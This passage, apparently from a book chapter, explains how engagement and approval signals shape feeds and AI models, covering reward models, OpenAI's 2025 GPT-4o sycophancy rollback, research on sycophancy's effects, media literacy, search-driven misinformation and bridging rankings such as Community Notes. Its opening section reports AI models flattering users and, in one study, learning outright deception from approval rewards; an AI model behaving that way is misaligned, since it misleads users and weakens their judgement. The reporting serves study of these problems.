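Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which reward signals rate the model's replies and training makes highly rated ones more likely. One common signal comes from a second model, the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. It gives each reply a score *r* so that

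**probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The reward model learns whatever predicts those choices. If people tend to choose replies that praise them, praise raises the score.

Companies combine several signals, and how they weight them matters as much as it does in a feed. In this invented example, a user asks whether to quit a job to sell an unpromising invention.

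| Signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal (accuracy, helpfulness, safety) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Users' thumbs up | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total, with a 20% weight on thumbs up | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total, with a 40% weight on thumbs up | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the flattering reply once thumbs up count for more than a third of the total. The training works correctly whether or not they exceed that share. Taken further, the same process can produce outright deception, as it did in the simulated booking service that Williams and colleagues studied.

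### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

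According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and outsiders cannot verify it without access to the training data.

The usual tests did not catch the problem. The update scored well on standard evaluations, and users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. None of the pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

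OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. These promises change how the company checks a model, but users may keep approving of flattery.

### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence on how sycophancy affects people. It found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. It then reported three experiments with 2,405 participants.

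Cheng and colleagues had described two of the experiments in a 2025 preprint. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel in which most readers on Reddit had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either supported the narrator or agreed with the Reddit majority, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows how far the sycophantic version changed participants' answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

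| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| The AI's replies were good | +0.64 | +0.46 |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that looked only at these ratings would conclude that the sycophantic version was the better product.

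One possible reason is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often. It could therefore strengthen someone's belief that they were right without saying anything false, much as a feed can by showing only one side's posts. The experiments compared two chatbots, so they don't show whether either was better or worse than talking to a friend or to nobody. They also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they apologised.

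Newer work suggests that the incentive remains. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with an AI that was unmodified, instructed to be objective, or instructed to be sycophantic. The unmodified version was substantially sycophantic in the researchers' tests. People rated it an average of 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective version. However, they also found the objective version much less respectful, so some of them may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. Developers might lose less approval if they could make an assistant disagree politely.

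Warning users about sycophancy seems to do little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used several of the same measures as Cheng and colleagues and found that labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

The effects may also build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,400 American adults were assigned a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks, on topics chosen because agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers conclude that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. People who find talking to friends harder than talking to a chatbot may consult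 their friends less, and so hear less disagreement.

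## What source checking and media literacy can and cannot do

Source checking means judging a claim by who made it, why, and on what evidence. Media literacy is the wider set of skills for finding, judging and interpreting media content. Popular writing on curation systems sometimes claims that neither helps when every item is true and the distortion comes from which items the system shows. cloudstreet-dev's *Non-Adversarial Harm*, a chapter of an online book, says, "You cannot fact-check an omission."

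The same chapter ends with advice to look for useful but dull material, vary one's sources, and ask which caveats a summary has probably dropped. These are all media literacy practices, so even the author doesn't seem to hold the claim in its strongest form.

### Reading like a fact-checker

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students often stayed on the site and trusted features that anyone can fake, such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers left almost at once and opened new tabs to look up what others said about the organisation behind the site, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*. The fact-checkers reached sounder conclusions in much less time.

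The fact-checkers also looked through a page of search results before choosing one, a habit known as click restraint. Stanford News (2017) reports that some historians and students who read laterally clicked indiscriminately on the top results. They didn't understand how search engine optimisation, the practice of getting a page ranked higher, affects the order. The fact-checkers' skill thus included some knowledge of how search results are selected.

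People can learn to check sources. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of courses in source checking, with 17,120 participants. Training improved results by an average of 0.42 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had a larger effect than other methods, at 0.55, and some courses took only 15 minutes. However, training improved people's search behaviour (0.51) more than their judgements of whether a source was credible (0.29), even though its purpose is to improve those judgements.

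The results also varied widely. Fendt and colleagues expect the effect in a new study to fall between −0.33 and 1.17, which implies that training would make people worse in roughly one study in seven. They think it unlikely that researchers left many disappointing results unpublished, but one of their own tests suggests otherwise. About 51% of the results were statistically significant, but the test estimated that if researchers had published everything, only 16% would have been, or 32% at most.

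### Short tips and lasting effects

A platform can show advice to far more people than a classroom course can reach. In April 2017 Facebook put tips for spotting false news at the top of people's feeds in 14 countries. One tip was to be sceptical of headlines that make shocking claims. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) tested versions of these tips in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. The table shows how many Americans rated headlines as accurate.

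| Headlines | Without tips | With tips |
|---|---|---|
| False, straight afterwards | 32% | 24% |
| False, about three weeks later | 33% | 29% |
| Mainstream, straight afterwards | 57% | 55% |
| Mainstream, about three weeks later | 59% | 57% |

The paper reports this as a 26.5% improvement in telling mainstream from false news. On a four-point scale, people without the tips rated mainstream headlines about 0.55 points more accurate than false ones, and the tips widened that gap by 0.15 points. Three weeks later, about a third of the gain remained. In India, a highly educated online sample improved by 17.5% at first, but the gain had disappeared by the second survey. Among people interviewed face to face in a largely rural area of northern India, the tips had no detectable effect.

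The tips also made no measurable difference to which news or fact-checking sites Americans visited afterwards, although the researchers could track only some participants.

Larger collections of trials show a more favourable average effect. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants. Training reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 standard deviations, improved people's ability to tell true information from misinformation by 0.76, and reduced sharing of misinformation by 1.04. The sharing figure needs caution because researchers usually ask people what they would share instead of observing what they actually share.

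Another method, *inoculation*, teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques before they meet them, often through a game or short video. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments and found that both games and videos improved people's judgement. But *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that a well-known inoculation game helped people tell true Indian headlines from false ones.

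More teaching doesn't reliably keep the effects of training from fading. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), a review focused on the Global South, concludes that intensive courses are not necessarily better than brief ones. Motivation may matter more. A Hungarian trial, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, appealed to people's role in their families and still found an effect of 0.21 standard deviations after four weeks. Even if the effects last, voluntary training may miss those who need it, as *Countering Misinformation* notes.

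### Better judgement or more doubt

Most people can already tell true news from false when asked. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news. They were also slightly better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones, so many people may already be too sceptical.

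Media literacy trials are usually scored by the gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people accept. This gap can grow when people become more suspicious of all headlines, even if they get no better at telling true from false. Suppose people accept 95% of true headlines and 60% of false ones, a gap of 35 points. On a standard model of such judgements, added suspicion alone might lower those figures to 83% and 33%, widening the gap to 50 points.

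In *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation*, Altay and Pfänder propose to reanalyse earlier trials with a method that separates people's skill at detecting false news from their general suspicion of news. Applied to the American percentages in the table, the method suggests that Facebook's tips improved people's skill but also made them trust real news somewhat less.

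Whether the tips help overall depends on how much false news people see. Straight after reading them, people believed about 7 percentage points fewer false headlines and 2 points fewer mainstream ones. If someone reads 1,000 headlines and ten are false, the tips would lead them to believe about one fewer false headline and doubt about 20 more real ones. On these figures, the tips reduce the total number of mistakes only if more than about 22% of headlines are false. Survey participants saw one false headline for every two mainstream ones, a far higher share than most people see in daily life. However, believing a false headline may do more harm than doubting a true one. The two-point fall in belief in mainstream headlines was also small, and the researchers could no longer detect it reliably three weeks later.

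Not all media literacy training makes people more skeptical of accurate news. The Hungarian trial found no change in how people judged real news. But the title of a trial with cancer stories reports that *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* of both inaccurate and accurate news.

In a 2018 talk, the technology researcher danah boyd warned that media literacy teaching can make students easier targets for people who want to spread doubt, if students learn to question every source but not when to trust one. Russia's state broadcaster RT, for example, has used the slogan "Question More". Trials that ask people to rate a few headlines can't show whether years of such teaching would make them cynical. But her warning applies less to lateral reading, which also helps people recognize when a source deserves their trust.

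### What checking each item misses

Suppose a careful reader of the town feed checks a post about the council quarrel. The reporter exists, the newspaper has a good reputation, and the minutes confirm the quotations, so the reader correctly concludes that the post is accurate. After 40 such checks, the reader has confirmed 40 quarrels and probably feels surer than before that the town is an angry place.

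The reader can't check the posts that the ranking left out, or the rule that excluded them.

The trials above don't test whether training helps people recognise when a set of true items is unrepresentative. Fendt and colleagues sorted the outcomes of their 64 studies into search behaviour, reasoning, knowledge of sources and judgements of credibility. The other meta-analysis covered belief, discernment and sharing. A trial could test this skill by showing people a biased feed of accurate posts and asking them to estimate how common quarrels are in the town.

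Detecting every falsehood can still leave most of the harm in place. Estimates from the Facebook vaccine study suggest that readers who ignored every link flagged by fact-checkers would have avoided only about 2% of the fall in willingness to be vaccinated.

But a reader can check an omission after working out what is missing. A search will confirm that the doctor in the vaccination story died two weeks after his shot. A reader who also asks how many people his age die in any two weeks can look up the figure and judge the story against it. This is still source checking, but the reader is checking how often something happens instead of whether it happened.

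Most readers won't check the source of every post. Fendt and colleagues suggest that an experienced person can check a source laterally in about a minute. At that rate, someone who sees 200 posts a day would need more than three hours to check them all. Fendt and colleagues also point out that publishers and reviewers used to do more of this checking before publication, while open platforms leave it to users who may not know they are now responsible for it.

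Checking disputed posts can even lead a ranking system to show a reader more of them. X's 2023 formula favoured posts whose conversations a user was likely to open and stay in. It could not distinguish staying to enjoy a quarrel from staying to check it, so a reader who investigated every quarrel might have received more of them.

### When the search results mislead

People who check a claim usually start with a search engine, which is also a curation system. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants judged whether popular news articles were true, in most cases within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

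In the first and fifth experiments, the researchers told some people to search online and compared them with people who were not told to. In the others, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to or subtracted from the share of people who rated an article as true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles, mainstream sites | True articles, low-quality sites |
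|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | +5.7 | +4.5 | +10.5 |
| 2. New articles, judged twice | +7.1 | −2.4 (not significant) | +8.1 |
| 3. The same articles months later | +6.6 | No significant change | +11.5 |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | No significant change | +8.5 |
| 5. New articles, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +9.1 | +23 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

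A browser extension in the fifth experiment recorded what Google showed people. When they searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one. The researchers suspect the cause is *data voids*, subjects on which a search engine finds few credible pages, so it fills the results with poor ones.

One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among participants' searches containing "famine", 63% of those that also contained "engineered" returned an unreliable site, and none of the others did. Reliable outlets rarely use such a phrase, so searching for it mostly finds pages that repeat the story. More generally, 77% of searches that copied a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

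The searcher therefore gets a biased sample of pages and takes their agreement as confirmation. People with poor results were more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched, while people whose results were all highly reliable were about as likely to believe it as those who hadn't. This comparison doesn't prove that poor results caused the belief, because people who got them also differed in other ways, such as having lower digital literacy.

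The finding also depends on what counts as false. The fact-checkers often disagreed, so Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker had changed their rating. The effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments.

The experiments gave only brief instructions to search, so they did not test a proper course in lateral reading. In another study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online than before. They already had doubts before searching, when their average rating of the content was 2.2, and it fell to 1.9 afterwards. Searching had the opposite effect in Aslett's fourth experiment, which was also about COVID-19, so the topic alone doesn't explain the difference.

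These findings are a good reason to stop telling people simply to "look it up". Better advice would be to search for the claim in neutral words, look through the results before clicking, and find out who runs the sites that agree with it.

### Teaching how ranking works

Media literacy can also teach people that a feed shows only a selection of posts, which many don't realize. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues (2015) showed 40 Facebook users everything their friends had posted alongside the posts their feeds had shown them. More than half hadn't known that Facebook filtered their feeds. Some had thought that friends were deliberately leaving them out, when the feed had not shown them the posts. Months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as before, but they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control.

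That exercise addressed the selection directly by showing people what was missing. But it was small, had no control group and relied on access to friends' posts that outsiders don't normally have. It also didn't test whether people formed a more accurate picture of anything beyond their own friends.

Enke's laboratory experiment gives better evidence that a reminder can help, since a hint about the missing numbers made participants' estimates more accurate. But they knew the exact selection rule. Someone who learns only that feeds favour quarrels can infer that their town is probably calmer than it looks online, but not by how much. They might also overcorrect and dismiss a real dispute as a product of the algorithm.

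Understanding how a feed works may protect people's beliefs more than their feelings. The review *Problematic Social Media Use Interventions for Mental Health Outcomes in Adolescents* describes a social media literacy programme that had no effect on teenagers' body image or symptoms of depression. The researchers who ran it suggested that knowing about a harm doesn't necessarily protect people from it. A girl may know that an app selects photographs of unusually attractive people and still feel worse after seeing 50 of them. Warning labels on flattering chatbots also protected people only weakly.

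### Ignoring, rearranging and sampling

In *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020), Anastasia Kozyreva, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig propose tools that demand less effort. They want simple decision aids, based on what fact-checkers do, to make checking information as automatic as looking both ways before crossing a road. They also discuss *self-nudging*, in which people change their own surroundings so that they need less willpower, for example by turning off notifications or moving an app off the phone's home screen.

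In a 2023 paper on "critical ignoring", Kozyreva, Wineburg, Hertwig and a colleague argued that people also need to learn what not to read. They recommended three habits: self-nudging, lateral reading to decide quickly whether a source deserves any attention, and not responding to malicious users. They reasoned that attention is limited, so carefully examining worthless material leaves less of it for good material.

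Ignoring a post can affect what the system selects in a way that checking it does not, because a reader who scrolls past a quarrel gives the system no reply to learn from. It also saves the hours that checking every post would take. But people have to resist posts that the ranking picked because they are likely to attract them. *Digital Addiction* describes phone users who limited their own screen time, which suggests that many people would welcome help with this. People can also ignore the wrong things, such as a real scandal about a politician they like. And a reader who avoids quarrels may become calmer without learning how common quarrels are.

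A reader needs a sample from outside the feed to learn that. Suppose 5% of the posts written in the town are hostile, but 30% of those in the reader's feed are. If the reader drew 50 posts at random from the whole town, there would be a more than 99% chance that at most seven of them (14%) were hostile. This rough estimate would be much closer to the truth than the roughly 30% the reader would see in 2,000 posts from the feed.

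No major feed is known to offer a random draw like this, but people can use substitutes. Opinion polls are designed to sample people regardless of how often they post, and crime figures don't depend on which burglaries make good stories. Reading more outlets helps only if they choose their material differently. Five newspapers that all report burglaries and ignore quiet nights will give much the same picture of crime as one.

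Sampling also weakens the objection that individual defence takes too much effort. A reader who looks up the town's crime rate once can use it to interpret hundreds of crime stories without checking any of them. The method fails where nobody has collected the figures, and readers have to suspect that their impression is false before they will look for them.

### How much of the claim survives

Readers can do something about selection, so the strong claim is false as it stands. They can ask how common an event is, look for figures from outside the feed, word their searches neutrally and ignore material meant to provoke them. The trials reviewed here give little evidence of how many people would learn to do this, or how long they would keep it up. The claim does hold for the source checking that most courses teach, because a reader can correctly judge whether each item is true and who produced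 it and still have a false picture of the town.

Individual defence also does little for anyone else. In the earlier example, the council quarrel outranked the library because a reply counted for ten likes. If nothing else changed, the library would rank first only if more than two-thirds of the people who would have replied to the quarrel learned not to. The company could get the same result by changing how much a reply counts.

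## Ranking by other objectives and letting others choose the ranking

A company that lowered the weight on replies would still have to decide what to weight more heavily. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that a recommender has to maximise something, so it isn't enough to say what it should avoid. A rule against promoting falsehoods, for example, doesn't determine which of the day's true stories a news app should show first.

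A platform can choose a better objective itself, or let users and outside firms choose one.

### Surveys, values and editorial targets

A platform can rank by what people say they value. It asks a small share of users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and adds the prediction to the score, multiplied by a weight. In the earlier example, with a reply worth ten likes, the library post scored 0.20 and the quarrel 0.54. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that this user would call the library post worthwhile, and a 30% chance for the quarrel. The library post then ranks first only if the weight is above about 1.1.

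This method learns from the few people who answer surveys, and it reproduces their biases. For instance, the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences had fewer posts by the reader's political opponents.

*Value-based ranking* scores a post by its content instead of by people's reactions to it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a language model labels how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values, such as caring or achievement. The post's score is the sum of these strengths, each multiplied by a weight, so a negative weight on a value pushes down posts that express it. The researchers chose Schwartz's system because it specifies which values conflict. This makes the trade-offs explicit, since a feed can't prioritize every value at once.

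Publishers can also set the mix of subjects in their recommendations. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that multiplies each article's predicted chance of a click by its category's target share of recommendations divided by the category's current share. If crime stories make up 30% of recommendations and the editors want 18%, the method multiplies each crime story's score by 0.6.

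They tested this on past records from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, whose owner employs some of the team. Moving towards the mix of articles that editors had made available improved predictions of what people would click on, while moving towards equal shares for all categories generally made them worse. An editorial target therefore need not conflict with readers' interests. But no reader saw the new rankings, so the test can't show how people would respond.

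### Agreement across a divide

*Bridging-based ranking* favours items approved by people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which Twitter began testing in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes adding context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

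Originally, Twitter showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. A large group on one side could therefore push through a note that everyone on the other side rejected. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which uses matrix factorisation, the technique that Netflix once used to recommend films. For each rater *u* and note *n*, the software predicts

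**rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n**

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is this rater's leniency.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's. Their product raises the prediction when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain.

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software isn't given information about anyone's politics. It looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings, and in doing so assigns opposite viewpoints to people who keep disagreeing about the same notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the software attributes as much of the variation as it can to viewpoint, so a high i_n means that people with different viewpoints found the note helpful.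 According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In this invented example, 100 people rate two notes. Ninety have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have −1. All are equally lenient, and μ is 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 90 | 90 | 72 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 10 | 0 | 8 |
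| Share of all ratings | 90% | 80% |
| Result under the old 84% rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Viewpoint of the note (f_n) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remaining helpfulness (i_n) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Result under the bridging rule | Not shown | Shown |

Note A has an average rating of 1 from one side and 0 from the other. The midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting μ (0.2) leaves 0.3. Another 900 favourable ratings from the larger side would not change that. Both sides give note B an average of 0.8, which leaves 0.6 after subtracting μ.

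The actual calculation also pulls the estimates towards zero, most strongly for notes and raters with few ratings. People may divide along more than one line, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) tests a version of the model with two viewpoint scores for each person and note.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked for Twitter, found that notes selected this way informed readers better than the average note did. People who saw them were also less likely to reshare the post.

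The change may also have affected the volunteers. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before Twitter switched to bridging on 28 February 2022 with the seven months after. Contributors split less cleanly into two camps after the switch, and their score on the researchers' index of this split fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The same pattern appeared among people active in both periods, so newcomers alone don't explain it. The study is observational, though, so other changes at Twitter might explain the pattern.

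The evidence that the notes themselves improved is weak. Ten independent evaluators gave 160 notes an average score of 15.5 before the switch and 28.8 after it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Requiring agreement can also delay notes or keep them from being displayed. Bertani and colleagues cite findings that only about 13% of posts with a note have one displayed, and that it appears an average of 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. If the number still to come keeps halving at that rate, about 95% of reposts have happened by 26 hours.

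Community Notes also leaves the order of the feed unchanged. A note under the story about the doctor's death could give the number of people his age who die in any two weeks, but a true report of the council quarrel won't get a note about how many quiet meetings readers didn't hear about.

### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative rankings for whole feeds. They held a competition, chose three of the entries and added two rankings of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. It sent the first few dozen posts in their feeds to the team's server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page displayed them. The team randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings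 or to a control group that kept the platform's own ranking.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Bridging, less toxicity | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | Not significant |
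| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Added news | Inserted stories on the user's interests from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

The researchers had decided in advance to judge the experiment mainly by the five rankings combined.

| Outcome, all five rankings combined | Effect |
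|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Trust in people generally (100-point scale) | +1.7 points |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

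The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports such violence. Even the ranking that added news didn't improve people's knowledge of the news.

Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5-point change with two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. They also compare it with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues achieved by demoting hostile posts on X, but the 2.1 points reflect only warmth towards the other party. Part of the 1.5-point change came from people becoming cooler towards their own party, so their feelings towards opponents improved by less than 1.5 points.

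The result for polarisation could be a false positive. The team registered ten main outcomes. If the rankings had affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten tests would pass the usual 5% threshold. The estimates for all five rankings pointed the same way, which makes a false positive less likely. However, the five groups share one control group, so anything unusual about that group would affect all five estimates.

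Users spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and about 19 seconds more on X. This is good evidence that a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing much of its users' time, although the paper's subtitle, which describes reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", fits X better than the other two platforms. The researchers take the result on X as a sign that the platform's ranking was not the best possible one for society or for business.

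People's experiences got worse mainly under the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The survey asked whether people had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them negatively or was bad for the world. The researchers don't know why the answers worsened, but they suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced posts from accounts users had chosen to follow. The bridging ranking that also demoted toxic posts reduced polarisation without significantly worsening the survey answers, which makes it the most promising of the five.

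The participants who stayed to the end may not resemble ordinary users, so the results may not apply more widely. Of the people who completed the first survey, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 3,739 completed the last one. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, which helps keep the groups comparable. Google's Jigsaw unit helped to fund the study, supplied the software for the two bridging rankings and employed two of the authors.

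The effect might be larger if a whole platform adopted such a ranking. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, and politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently for a few thousand people.

### Fewer posts from the most extreme users

A trial on the social network Bluesky came closer to testing whether a different ranking gives people a more accurate picture. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", moved down posts from people who post unusually often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive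 ones more likely.

Before the election, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and after the election it contained nearly 80% more. People with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, which the researchers had not expected.

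The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed and gave people a more accurate idea of what others considered acceptable. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Showing fewer posts from the most active users also makes the feed more representative of the network's members, even if everything those users post is true.

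The diversified feed's reported advantages are over the engagement feed, so they don't show that it was better than a chronological one. Bluesky's users also lean left, and the feeds did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

### A new proxy for an old one

Any new objective is also a proxy. "Helpful to both sides" stands in for accuracy or fairness, and a classifier's compassion score stands in for compassion. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the researchers planned to use a classifier for nuance but dropped it because it mostly measured comment length. Ranking by it would have promoted long comments.

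An imperfect proxy can still be a large improvement. In the earlier model, a post had worth V and reactive pull R. Engagement was V + 2R, the reader's welfare was V − R, and posts that scored at the engagement level only one in 80 reaches gave the reader an average welfare of −1. Suppose the platform finds an objective that still rewards pull, but only half as much as worth, V + 0.5R. An equally rare score on this objective is 2.5. Posts with that score have an average worth of 2 and an average pull of 1, so the reader's average welfare is +1.

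That calculation assumes producers don't adapt, but they will if their audience or income depends on the score. The harm from this depends on what they have to do to score well. A writer can raise a score based on replies by starting a quarrel, but raising a bridging score without cheating requires writing something that opponents also approve of, which may be worth having.

People can also game it dishonestly, by coordinating accounts that seem to disagree. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* uses simulations to study this kind of weakness. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists safeguards that X has added, such as looking for raters who act together.

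Even honest volunteers respond to incentives. New contributors to Community Notes must show that their ratings match the eventual consensus before they can write notes. Bertani and colleagues suggest that this requirement may explain the rise in negative ratings. A volunteer can reject a note by pointing to one obvious flaw, but usually has to check that the sources support a note before approving it.

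Agreement can also conflict with other aims, such as accuracy, because both sides can agree on something false. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports an experiment in which a bridging ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, but a different "intelligence" ranking made people's factual judgements more accurate. A campaign against a real injustice may also divide people and express outrage, so a ranking that demotes divisive and outraged posts would reduce its audience.

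Somebody has to decide how much each aim should count. Ranking by engagement is also a choice, and companies made it without asking their users, though critics of redesign sometimes treat the need to choose as a reason to keep it. A company that changes its objective should at least measure the side effects, such as the worse experiences that accompanied lower polarisation in the ranking challenge, and say what it has chosen, though publishing the choice doesn't give anyone else a say in it.

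### Buttons that tell the system no

The simplest way to let users influence the ranking is a control inside the app, such as "not interested" or a choice between two feeds. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?*, using data from 22,722 volunteers. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "dislike" prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%. Mozilla campaigns on this issue, but its figures fit a common complaint that the buttons do little.

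People also find it hard to judge whether a control works. The 2022 review by Stray and colleagues cites research in which controls that did nothing still made users more satisfied, and other research in which people didn't notice the large effects of controls that worked. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore keep controls that do nothing and remove ones that work.

Many people leave the settings alone. Most participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had been using X's ranked feed, although they could have switched to the chronological one. Some no doubt preferred the ranked feed. Some laws now require certain platforms to offer such a choice, but this doesn't ensure people will use it.

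Users can also steer a feed through what they open and ignore. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates what this takes. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. The reflective side decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive side determines how long the user stays. The system wants time spent, and it can recommend either of two kinds of item:

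- The tempting kind holds people for longer.
- The rewarding kind does this user more good, though the tempting kind also has some value.

To teach the system, the user has to refuse tempting items and give up what they would have gained from them. This pays off only for someone who looks far enough ahead. When other users' behaviour pushes the system towards tempting items, the user must take into account more than

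**rewarding value / (rewarding value − tempting value)**

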